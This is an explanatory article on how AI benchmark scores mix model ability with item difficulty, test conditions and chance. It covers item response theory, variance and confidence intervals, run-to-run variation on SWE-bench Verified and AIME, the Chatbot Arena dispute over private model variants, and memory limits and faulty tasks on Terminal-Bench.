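# How AI evaluations separate a system's ability from question difficulty, test conditions and luck

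## What a test score is made of

An AI evaluation is a test for an AI system, made up of a set of questions or tasks, a rule for marking the answers, and a score, usually the percentage the system got right. When many developers run the same evaluation, people call it a benchmark. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments read them as a ranking of how capable or safe the systems are. But the percentage also depends on how hard the questions were, on the conditions of the test and on luck. School examiners met this problem long ago, because they had to compare pupils who sat different papers, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their methods.

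Suppose language model A has an ability of 1 and takes a test of easy items (an item is a single question or task), each with a difficulty of −1. Language model B has an ability of 2 and takes a test of hard items, each with a difficulty of 2. On average, A scores 88% and B scores 50%. B is the stronger model, but the percentages alone make A look stronger.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

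These numbers come from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that put test takers and items on a common scale. In the simplest version, the probability P that a test taker gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The expected score depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. For A the gap is 2, and 1/(1 + exp(−2)) is 0.88. For B the gap is 0, which always gives 0.5. If the two models had swapped tests, B would have scored 95% on the easy items and A 27% on the hard ones, so B does better than A on both tests.

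One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7, the constant e, on every item. On the easy test, A's odds are 7.4 to 1 and B's are 20 to 1; on the hard test, they are 0.37 to 1 and 1 to 1. B's odds are about 2.7 times A's on both tests because the difficulty cancels in the ratio. Georg Rasch, the Danish mathematician whose 1960 book gave this version its name, called the property specific objectivity. In *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, Truong and Koyejo (2025) compare it to the way mercury and alcohol thermometers should give the same reading at the same temperature.

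Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong test takers from weak ones. A second version of the formula gives each item a discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

With a = 1, this is the Rasch model again. If A's easy items had a = 2, A would score 98%, and with a = 0.5 only 73%. B would stay at 50% for any a, because its gap is zero. Multiple-choice tests add a floor, since a model guessing at random among four options is still right about a quarter of the time. A third version of the formula includes this floor, which would raise B's score from 50% to 62.5%.

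Under the Rasch model, the number of right answers holds all the information about ability that the test can give, so it makes no difference which items a system solved. But when items differ in discrimination, if two systems have the same total, the one that solved the more discriminating items gets the higher ability estimate. Rasch's followers throw out items that do not fit the model, while other psychometricians keep them and estimate a discrimination parameter, a, for each. An AI benchmark's headline percentage is based only on the number of right answers, so it is a complete summary only where the Rasch model fits. Truong and Koyejo recommend checking the fit before trusting the percentage.

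Item response theory (IRT) grew out of educational testing. Lord (1951), in *A Theory of Test Scores and Their Relation to the Trait Measured*, a report for the Educational Testing Service in the United States, began with the problem that the characteristics of a test's questions can sharply change the distribution of its scores. For decades, IRT required too much calculation for routine use. Large testing programmes began adopting it in the 1980s, and nearly all now rely on it.

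Under this formula, a single percentage determines only the gap between ability and difficulty. A's 88% gives a gap of 2, but an ability of 3 and a difficulty of 1 would produce the same score. Evaluators have to estimate the difficulties separately, normally from many other models' answers to the same items. Truong, Tu and colleagues point out in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* that without such estimates, average scores are comparable only between tests of similar difficulty, which are often hard to build. For example, two web agents of equal ability can get different scores because one runs into harder situations during a task.

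Truong and colleagues also fitted the Rasch model to the answers of 184 language models on 25 datasets. They estimated a language model's ability from 50 items and then predicted which of another 50 it would get right. Given one item that the language model solved and one that it failed, the Rasch model assigned the solved item a higher probability of success about 78% of the time. The plain average managed 50%, because it assigns the same probability to every item. The experiment therefore supports the difficulty estimates, but it doesn't show how much better the Rasch ability estimates are than plain averages.

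### The parts of a score

Ability and difficulty do not exhaust what goes into a result. A fuller account has five terms:

score = ability + item difficulty + test conditions + interactions + chance

Difficulty lowers a score, so it enters as a negative number. Test conditions are everything around the system that can change the result, including the wording of the prompt, the grader, the time limit and the computer. For agents, they also include the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and determines when it stops. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the same model gets different scores on the same items under two prompt formats. According to *Data*, a chapter of the same Stanford textbook, changing the format changes which capability the items measure.

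An interaction is the part of a score that comes from a particular pairing, such as a model with a scaffold, rather than from either one alone. Suppose model C scores 60% with scaffold X and 52% with scaffold Y, while model D scores 50% with X and 54% with Y. On average, C beats D by 4 points and X beats Y by 2. Those averages predict 57% for C with X, 3 points below its actual score. The difference arises because C and X work well together. A developer who tests only with X will correctly report that C leads by 10 points, and one who tests only with Y will correctly report that D leads by 2.

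In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) writes scores in much this way, with separate terms for the item, the prompt, the model, their pairings and the repetition of an identical call. The equation only lists these terms. Explaining scores also requires estimating how large each term is, which takes a measure of variation.

### Variance and the margin of error

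The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its own mean. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the quantity itself. An item that a model gets right with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. A test score is an average over n items, and averaging over independent items divides the variance by n. The standard deviation of the score, which statisticians call its standard error, is therefore

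standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For B on a 100-item test, the standard error is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 40% to 60%. If B took many such tests with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals would contain its true average. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged AI developers to report standard errors with their scores, when most question-and-answer benchmarks had none.

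The same calculation for A gives a standard error of 3.2 points and an interval from 82% to 94%. The two intervals are far apart, so anyone running an ordinary significance test would conclude that A is better. The arithmetic is correct, but each interval accounts only for luck in drawing items from one pool, not for A's pool being easier. A thousand more items would narrow both intervals and make the mistaken conclusion look firmer.

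Luck in a test score has more than one source. One model might solve the same 50 of 100 items on every attempt, while another has an even chance of solving each item. If both repeat the test, the first scores 50 again, while the second's score varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. If both instead take a new set of items drawn from the same pool, both scores vary by about 5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits total variance into the sum of two variance components, which are parts of the variation that each come from one source. Data variance comes from which items happened to be in the test. Prediction variance is run-to-run variation, the change in a score when the same system repeats the same test.

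Real models fall between the steady model and the erratic one. In Miller's example, a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. A third of the variance in its score then comes from the choice of items, and two thirds from randomness in its answers. On a 100-item test, averaging four runs per item lowers the standard error from 5 points to 3.5. Unlimited runs would lower it to 2.9, and only more items could lower it further.

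Adding questions to a test improves the precision of its score less when the questions resemble one another. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gives.

The largest component of the variance differs from test to test. Messing measured the components for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and for AILuminate, a safety test in which other language models grade the answers. On MMLU, the items accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score and prompt wording for less than 3%. On AILuminate, the largest share, 44%, came from the choice of grading model, and disagreement between graders over particular answers added another 17%. Extra budget would therefore be better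 spent on more items for MMLU and more graders for AILuminate.

These shares depend on the study's design, because a variance component describes only the variation the study includes. A study with only careful prompts will find that prompts hardly matter. Messing left out one MMLU prompt that failed to ask for a letter as the answer, so that many replies ended before giving one. If those replies had been counted as wrong, prompt wording's share would have risen to 70%.

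A confidence interval has the same weakness. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, the published intervals account only for variation between reruns of those tasks, and they separate 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing added the variation between tasks and the interaction between model and scaffold, which has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, all 16 pairs overlapped. Messing advises treating rerun-only intervals as a lower bound on the uncertainty. But Wang notes that if the particular items are all that anyone cares about, as in a driving theory test with a published list of questions, the choice of items adds no uncertainty and reruns measure all the luck.

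Chance also stops averaging out when someone picks the best of several results, which is called a selection effect. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model on separate 100-item tests, each with a standard error of 5 points, and publishes only the top score. On average, that score will be about 10 points too high. Twenty-seven is a realistic number, since Messing cites a finding that 27 private versions of Meta's Llama 4 went through Chatbot Arena, a ranking by user votes, before launch.

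### What a system controls

A natural rule is to give a system credit for what it controls. B does not control how hard its items are, and it only partly controls its answers, since it has an even chance of success on each item. That chance depends on B. If A attempted the same item, the probability of success would fall from 50% to 27%. So a system controls a result to the extent that replacing it with a different system, with everything else unchanged, would change the probabilities of the outcomes.

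Economists worked on this question in connection with pay. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed an employer who sees the outcome of someone's work but not the effort behind it. In the simplest form, which Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, presented as a Nobel lecture, the outcome is

x = e + ε

where e is effort and ε is everything outside the worker's control, such as the state of the market. The employer could let pay depend on some further fact y as well. The informativeness principle states when this is worth doing: if and only if y adds information about effort beyond what x already provides.

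Holmström argues that pay should be adjusted for outside factors, such as the market or competitors' results, because the worker does not control them. The outcome x already contains ε, so pay based on x alone depends partly on these factors. Measuring a factor correlated with ε and subtracting its effect helps to filter ε out. Under accountants' older controllability principle, pay should depend only on what the worker controls. Taken literally, that principle forbids this adjustment.

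In the 1979 paper, a repairman keeps a machine running. The machine can stop because of a part he maintains or a part he can't influence. If the employer can find out which part failed, they can write a better contract, under which the repairman earns more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. The lecture adds a case in which extra information is useless. Suppose a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes. Then the size of the loss tells the insurer nothing more about the precautions, so the insurer should charge the same deductible whatever the loss.

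How much to subtract depends on how accurately ε is measured. If ε were known exactly, x − ε would give e. With a proxy whose correlation with ε is 0.8, the best correction removes 64% of the variance that ε causes. Subtracting a very noisy proxy at full weight can add more variation than it removes. Holmstrom proved that any informative signal that costs nothing has some value, however noisy it is, but this assumes that the contract gives the signal its proper weight.

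Evaluation can use the statistical reasoning in Holmström's theorem without the part about incentives, since an AI system under test is not working for wages. Holmström remarks that the best contract looks as if the employer were drawing statistical inferences about effort, and evaluation needs only those inferences. The 1979 proof also relies on the "first-order approach", a simplifying assumption about how the worker chooses a level of effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* later dropped this assumption, and nothing corresponds to it when the aim is only to estimate an ability.

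Three cases are harder. One is a model's own inconsistency. Run-to-run variation is noise when estimating average ability, but it comes from the model and affects a user who runs a task only once. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. They score consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate over repeated runs, and averaging over tasks. The steady model above gets 1. The erratic one gets 0 in the long run, but would still average 0.2 with only five runs per task, so scores from few runs overstate the consistency of erratic agents. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.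 It makes sense to average the variation out of the ability estimate and report it separately.

The scaffold raises a different difficulty because it is unclear whose ability to measure. A company buying a finished coding agent wants to know the combined ability of the model and scaffold, while a researcher comparing two models wants to exclude the scaffold's contribution. *Data* treats the pair as the test taker in agent benchmarks and warns that an ability estimate reported under the model's name partly reflects the scaffold. The informativeness principle cannot settle this, because it is a guide to learning about e after someone has decided whose e to measure.

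A score can also reflect risks that the system chose to take. Holmström advises against completely removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay. Executives do not set the price, but their investment decisions depend on it, and a full correction would distort those decisions. In evaluation, the concern is more about giving proper credit than about incentives. A trading agent that holds many shares in a rising market did not cause the rise, but it did choose the exposure. If an evaluator subtracts everything the market contributed, the score loses the effect of that choice along with the luck, whether the choice was wise or reckless.

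### Four remedies

Repeating the test is the simplest way to reduce run-to-run variation, but it reduces no other kind. Some evaluators try to avoid repeated runs by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Miller advises against this. At zero temperature, a model that was right 60% of the time on a true-or-false question may always be right, and one that was right 40% of the time may always be wrong. In Miller's example, the run-to-run variation disappears, but the variation between questions triples, and repeating the test cannot reduce it. Lowering the temperature also means testing a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

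Modelling item difficulty, with item response theory (IRT) or a similar method, makes scores from different tests comparable. It requires answers from many models and some overlap between the tests. Wang has doubts about how well it works for language models. When models' answers vary a lot from run to run, a few answers to an item cannot show whether the item was hard or the models were unlucky.

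Where evaluators can choose the set-up, they can hold conditions fixed and give every system the same items, scaffold and machine. Wang compares a model that scored 50% on this year's exam with one that scored 60% on last year's. Last year's paper may have been easier. If both sat the same paper, the same 10 points mean more, because models tend to find the same questions hard and that shared variation drops out of the difference:

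variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant when only their overall scores are compared. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Using the same scaffold for both models still doesn't remove the interaction between model and scaffold, and may inflate the score of the model it happens to suit.

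Outside the laboratory, evaluators can't hold the conditions fixed and often can't measure them fully. They can still compare the system with a baseline, a simple reference that shows what one could score without the ability in question. On a four-option test, the baseline is the 25% a random guesser would average. In Holmström's setting, it is the performance of peers. If two workers face the same market, their outcomes are e₁ + ε and e₂ + ε, and the difference is e₁ − e₂, so nobody needs to measure ε. The comparison doesn't remove luck that affects only one worker, or any difference in the conditions they faced. The pass rate on last year's exam therefore can't serve as a baseline for this year's if last year's exam was easier.

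## SWE-bench Verified: running the same agent again

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks for AI agents. Each task starts from a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then check the result. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The rest already pass on the old code, and they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

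OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified by having 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark. The screening removed 68% of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that many of the tasks models still failed had faulty tests, and that models had seen some of the solutions in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Even if every task were sound, the same agent's score would still vary from run to run.

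The usual score is pass@1, the probability that an agent solves a task in one attempt, averaged over the tasks. Most developers estimate it by running the agent once on each task and reporting the percentage solved. OpenAI's first result on the benchmark, 33.2% for its model GPT-4o, came from a single run. If a developer changes an agent and its score rises from 31% to 33%, the agent has solved ten more of the 500 tasks, but the developer cannot tell from one run of each version whether the change caused the gain.

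### Sixty thousand attempts

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much such scores vary when the same setup is run again. They tested Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. They ran each model in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they wrote themselves that none of the models could have been trained in, and in R2E-Gym, the richer scaffold in which DeepSWE-preview had been trained. In each scaffold, they used the model's recommended temperature and then temperature 0. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

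DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature, but individual runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A developer could have seen scores within a few tasks of the 31% and 33% in the example above without changing anything. Across the 12 configurations, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better summary. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

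Run-to-run variation supplied about half the variance in DeepSWE-preview's score in R2E-Gym, and the choice of tasks supplied the rest. The average score was 34.4%, so the standard error formula gives √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points, for both sources together. The ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 1.5² is about half of 2.1².

Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation was 1.8 points for Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, 1.6 for Devstral-2 in nano-agent and 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent. It was never lower than at the recommended temperature, and in some configurations it was higher. The increases may be due to luck, because ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. The lower temperature also changed the performance being measured, at least for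 DeepSWE-preview, whose average in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2's average barely changed.

### Where the attempts diverge

A language model can produce different text in identical runs, even at temperature 0. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. But computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last decimal place can change which one the model writes.

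After that, the two runs continue from different text. The probability of every later token depends on what the model has already written, and an agent's text also determines which commands it runs and what it learns from them. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two runs first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Both positions are very early in an attempt, so temperature 0 delays the split but doesn't prevent it.

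In one task, the agent had to let programs loop over the pages of Django's Paginator, which divides long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In one run, the model went on to search a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. The example shows how a small difference can grow, but the runs had many later chances to diverge, so the wording at token 94 may not have decided the outcome.

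### Telling a gain from a lucky run

Suppose two agents are equally good and each one's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. A gap of 2 points or more in either direction will appear by chance about 35% of the time.

Averaging n runs of each agent shrinks the standard deviation of the difference to σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. A developer who wants to detect a true difference Δ has to satisfy two requirements. To keep false alarms down to 5%, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 of these standard deviations. To notice a real difference 80% of the time, Δ must lie another 0.84 above that threshold. Together they give

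n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, this is 2 × 2.1², or 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs. Comparing two agents therefore takes 9,000 attempts instead of 1,000. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs per agent for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they had observed:

| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
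| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. By the same formula, one run of each agent is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. The best published score on the benchmark rose by that much, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI stopped using it. The leading models' scores may vary less between runs than those in the experiment, because tasks that a model nearly always solves add little variation. But confirming steps of 1 or 2 points within that rise would still take repeated runs.

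The calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed. To also allow for luck in the choice of tasks, a developer can compare the old and new agents task by task. Suppose the new agent solves 170 tasks and the old one 160. Tasks that both solved or both failed don't affect the gap. If their results differ on 20 tasks, of which the new agent solved 15 and the old one 5, the standard error of the gap is √20, or about 4.5 tasks, and a ten-task lead is unlikely to be chance. If their results differ on 100 tasks, split 55 to 45, the standard error is ten tasks and the same lead could easily be chance.

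Pairing does not remove the luck in each run. A standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that two runs of the same agent disagree on roughly 110 of the 500 tasks. A developer who runs each agent once will therefore usually be in the same position as in the 55-to-45 example, even if the new version differs only slightly from the old one.

As on HumanEval, pairing works much better when combined with repetition. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two models that had started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model during training. With one attempt per task and results paired by task, the better model led by 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. When Wang averaged each task's results over five successive checkpoints, the lead grew to 3.5 standard errors. For models this similar, the standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of that from run-to-run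 variation, so averaging could reduce nearly all the noise. Averaging helps less with unrelated models, because they differ more in which tasks they tend to fail.

*Identical Runs, Different Results*, a September 2026 study, ran each pairing 52 times on one coding task and graded the quality of the finished work on a continuous scale instead of pass or fail. The results are precise for that task but don't show how the agents would compare on others.

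### Thirty-question maths tests

Scores vary more between runs on small tests. AIME 2024, a popular mathematical reasoning benchmark, has 30 questions from an American school competition, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model that scores about 30%, run-to-run variation alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 8.4 points on AIME 2024, compared with 2.0 on a test of 500 items.

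Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each for *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), changing only the seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. They recommend using at least ten seeds for tests of this size. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.6 points.

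Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers during training. Many of these models started from the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several maths tests, but in the re-test the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, and none was significantly better than the original. Light-R1, built on a larger model that scored 52.3%, reached 53.0%. Lucky seeds don't explain all the missing gains, because the researchers also standardised the prompts, software and hardware, and moving a model between computing clusters could shift its score by several points.

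Hochlehnert and colleagues count STILL-3 among the models with no significant improvement, but it averaged 34.7% on AIME 2024, 6 points above the original. With ten runs on each side, that gap is about 2.6 standard errors, more than run-to-run variation would normally produce. On AIME 2025, it led by only 1.7 points, well within the noise. Its training may have suited the 2024 questions better. Repeating AIME 2024 could not reveal this, because every run uses the same 30 questions.

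DeepScaleR's gains held up in the re-test, where it led the original model by about 8 points on both the 2024 and the 2025 exam papers. Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, also held up well across tests. The re-test cast doubt on published results, but it also showed which training methods had worked and which had only looked good in a favourable run.

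### The best of ten

A developer who reports only the best of several runs, or tests many versions and publishes only the winner, tends to overstate the system's ability. Suppose ten equally good systems are each measured with a standard error of 1.5 points. Each has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard errors above its true level, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The highest score is therefore at least 2.25 points too high about half the time, and on average it is 1.54 standard errors, or 2.3 points, too high.

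The multiplier grows slowly with the number of systems, from 0.56 for the best of two to 1.16 for the best of five and 2.25 for the best of 50. The excess depends more on the standard error. If the developer averages nine runs of each of the ten systems, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the excess falls to 0.8 points.

Real systems usually differ in ability, so the winner's lead is part luck and part ability. If the ten systems' true scores also have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winner will on average appear 3.3 points better than the typical system, and about half of that lead will be real. Running the winner again helps show how much of its lead is real. The new runs weren't used to choose the winner, so selection doesn't inflate their average.

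### The Chatbot Arena dispute

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Rasch formula but uses the opponent's ability in place of the item's difficulty. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them.

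*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased models on the site and published the score of only one. Its audit found the 27 private Llama 4 variants mentioned earlier, as well as ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. To show what private testing could gain, the team submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them.

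LMArena, the operator, disputed the findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. The intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points for each score and 15 for the difference, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. But such noise also causes the selection effect, and with a standard error of 11 points, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high.

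Singh and colleagues had also simulated the effect. They report a boost of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 in the body of the paper. LMArena objected that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary, and put the boost at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The multiplier for the best of ten supports the objection, because a 100-point gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, far more than voting noise produces. Most of that boost would have to come from real differences between the variants.

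LMArena argued that benchmarks are meant to find the better variant, and that any bias fades as new votes arrive after the variant is chosen. This is a fair answer about luck if the site collects enough new votes. LMArena had previously published scores after 2,000 votes, counting from the start of testing, so the votes used to choose the winner also counted toward its score. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

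Fresh votes don't address the complaint that a company testing 27 variants can release the one voters like best, while a company submitting one model has to guess which they would prefer. Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that this can let a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one. LMArena replied that any company may submit several variants, capacity permitting, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. In an earlier response, it had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this misses the point, because the company can choose which model to release after seeing the scores. Singh and colleagues wanted every tested variant's score made public. Testing more variants would still be an advantage, but readers could see how many a company had tested and take that into account when judging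 a high score.

### Scoring consistency

Run-to-run variation affects anyone who uses an agent. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview's pass@1 was 34.4%. Its pass@5, the chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts, was 52.9%, and its pass^5, the chance of solving it all five times, was 15.5%. On 37% of tasks, the agent would succeed in some of the five attempts and fail in others.

With ten runs per task, Bjarnason and colleagues could calculate these figures by counting every possible choice of five runs. If an agent solves a task in six of ten runs, its pass@1 is 60%. Its pass@5 is 100%, because only four runs failed and any five must include a success. Its pass^5 is 2.4%, because only six of the 252 possible choices of five runs are all successes.

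The consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, isolates this property. It is also closely tied to the standard deviation between runs. If luck on one task is independent of luck on another, then for a test of N tasks

consistency = 1 − 4Nσ²

where σ is a fraction instead of a number of points. DeepSWE-preview's 1.5 points on 500 tasks correspond to a consistency of 0.55. At temperature 0 in nano-agent, Qwen3-32B had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which gives 0.71, although it solved only 16.4% of the tasks. It was more consistent largely because it failed consistently. An agent that solved nothing would get a perfect 1, so the score is useful only next to pass@1.

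Rabanser and colleagues ran each model five times per task at temperature 0, on a test of general assistance and a test of customer service. Consistency was low for every model, including the most recent ones, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more in which one they try. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Each test used only one scaffold, and another might have made the same models more consistent.

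Researchers at Princeton, where this work was done, argued in a submission to the US standards agency NIST that running each task several times should be a basic requirement of evaluation. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives a practical reason to report consistency separately. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can identify what those tasks have in common and fix the fault, or users can avoid giving it such tasks. Neither remedy works if the agent fails on different tasks from run to run.

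How much this variation between runs matters depends on whether anyone checks the work. A programmer with a good set of tests can run DeepSWE-preview five times and keep a solution that passes, which raises the success rate close to the agent's pass@5 of 52.9%. A company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised gets one attempt per customer, and the agent may get a request wrong today that it handled correctly yesterday.

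## Terminal-Bench: machines, scaffolds and faulty tasks

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a computer's command line and a task, such as compiling a program, training a small model or cracking a password. Each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 has written instructions, a reference solution, a set of tests, and a container, which is a sealed-off environment with its own files and programs. One physical machine can run many containers, so each has limits on processor cores and memory. The agent also has a time limit.

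The scaffold gives the model the instructions, runs each command the model writes, and returns the output so the model can choose its next command. When the agent stops or its time runs out, the tests check what it left in the container. A command can succeed on a large machine and fail on a small one, so two developers who run the same agent on different machines can get different scores. In a multiple-choice evaluation, the machine doesn't affect whether an answer is correct.

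### Memory limits

Container software reserves a set amount of memory for each container and kills the container if its memory use reaches a separate limit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at first set both the reservation and the limit to the amount that each Terminal-Bench task specifies, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The company noticed that its scores did not match the public leaderboard, whose hosting provider lets containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

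Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes a test of six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification to no limits. The model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same. The agent scored 6 points higher without limits than under strict enforcement, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

Raising the limits to three times the specification mainly prevented spurious crashes. Container errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score rose by only about 2 points, which is within the noise, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits altogether cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. Unless the rest was luck, it came from the agent solving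 tasks that it previously could not, because it now had enough memory to install large packages and run demanding test suites.

The boundary at three times the specification is approximate. If Anthropic used an ordinary significance test, its reported p-value of 0.40 for a 2-point gain implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. The true gain from tripling the ceiling could then be as large as 6 points, and the later rise of almost 4 points is less than two standard errors. The evidence for two separate effects comes as much from what agents did with the extra memory as from the scores.

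In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some agents start by installing the usual Python packages for data science, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. A crash during installation therefore partly reflects the agent's approach, not just bad luck. Tight limits reward agents that use few resources, while generous limits reward agents that can exploit a large machine. Both abilities may be worth measuring, but readers need to know the limits to tell which one a score reflects.

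Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the reserved amount and the ceiling separately, with enough room between them to absorb spikes but not enough to raise scores noticeably. It also advises scepticism about leads under 3 points until developers have documented and matched their set-ups. This threshold comes from one company's tests, mainly of its own models, and it would differ on other benchmarks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The effect of extra memory varied even among Anthropic's models, so a change of machine could alter one model's lead over another.

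### Faulty tasks

A faulty test can reject a correct solution no matter how large a machine the agent runs on. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (31%), even though people and language models had reviewed the tasks before release. OpenAI estimated a similar share, 30%, for SWE-Bench Pro.

In the audit, AI agents compared each task's files with records of earlier attempts and with users' complaints, and reran the reference solution. Human maintainers then decided what to change, and the audit still relied heavily on their judgement. They eventually revised 28 tasks, 20 of which the agents had caught, and left alone another 15 that the agents had flagged.

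In 16 of the tasks, the tests didn't match the instructions, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. Twelve had stopped working properly because a software package, website or online service had changed since the benchmark's release. Eight had unsuitable resource limits or other problems with the environment. Some tasks had more than one defect.

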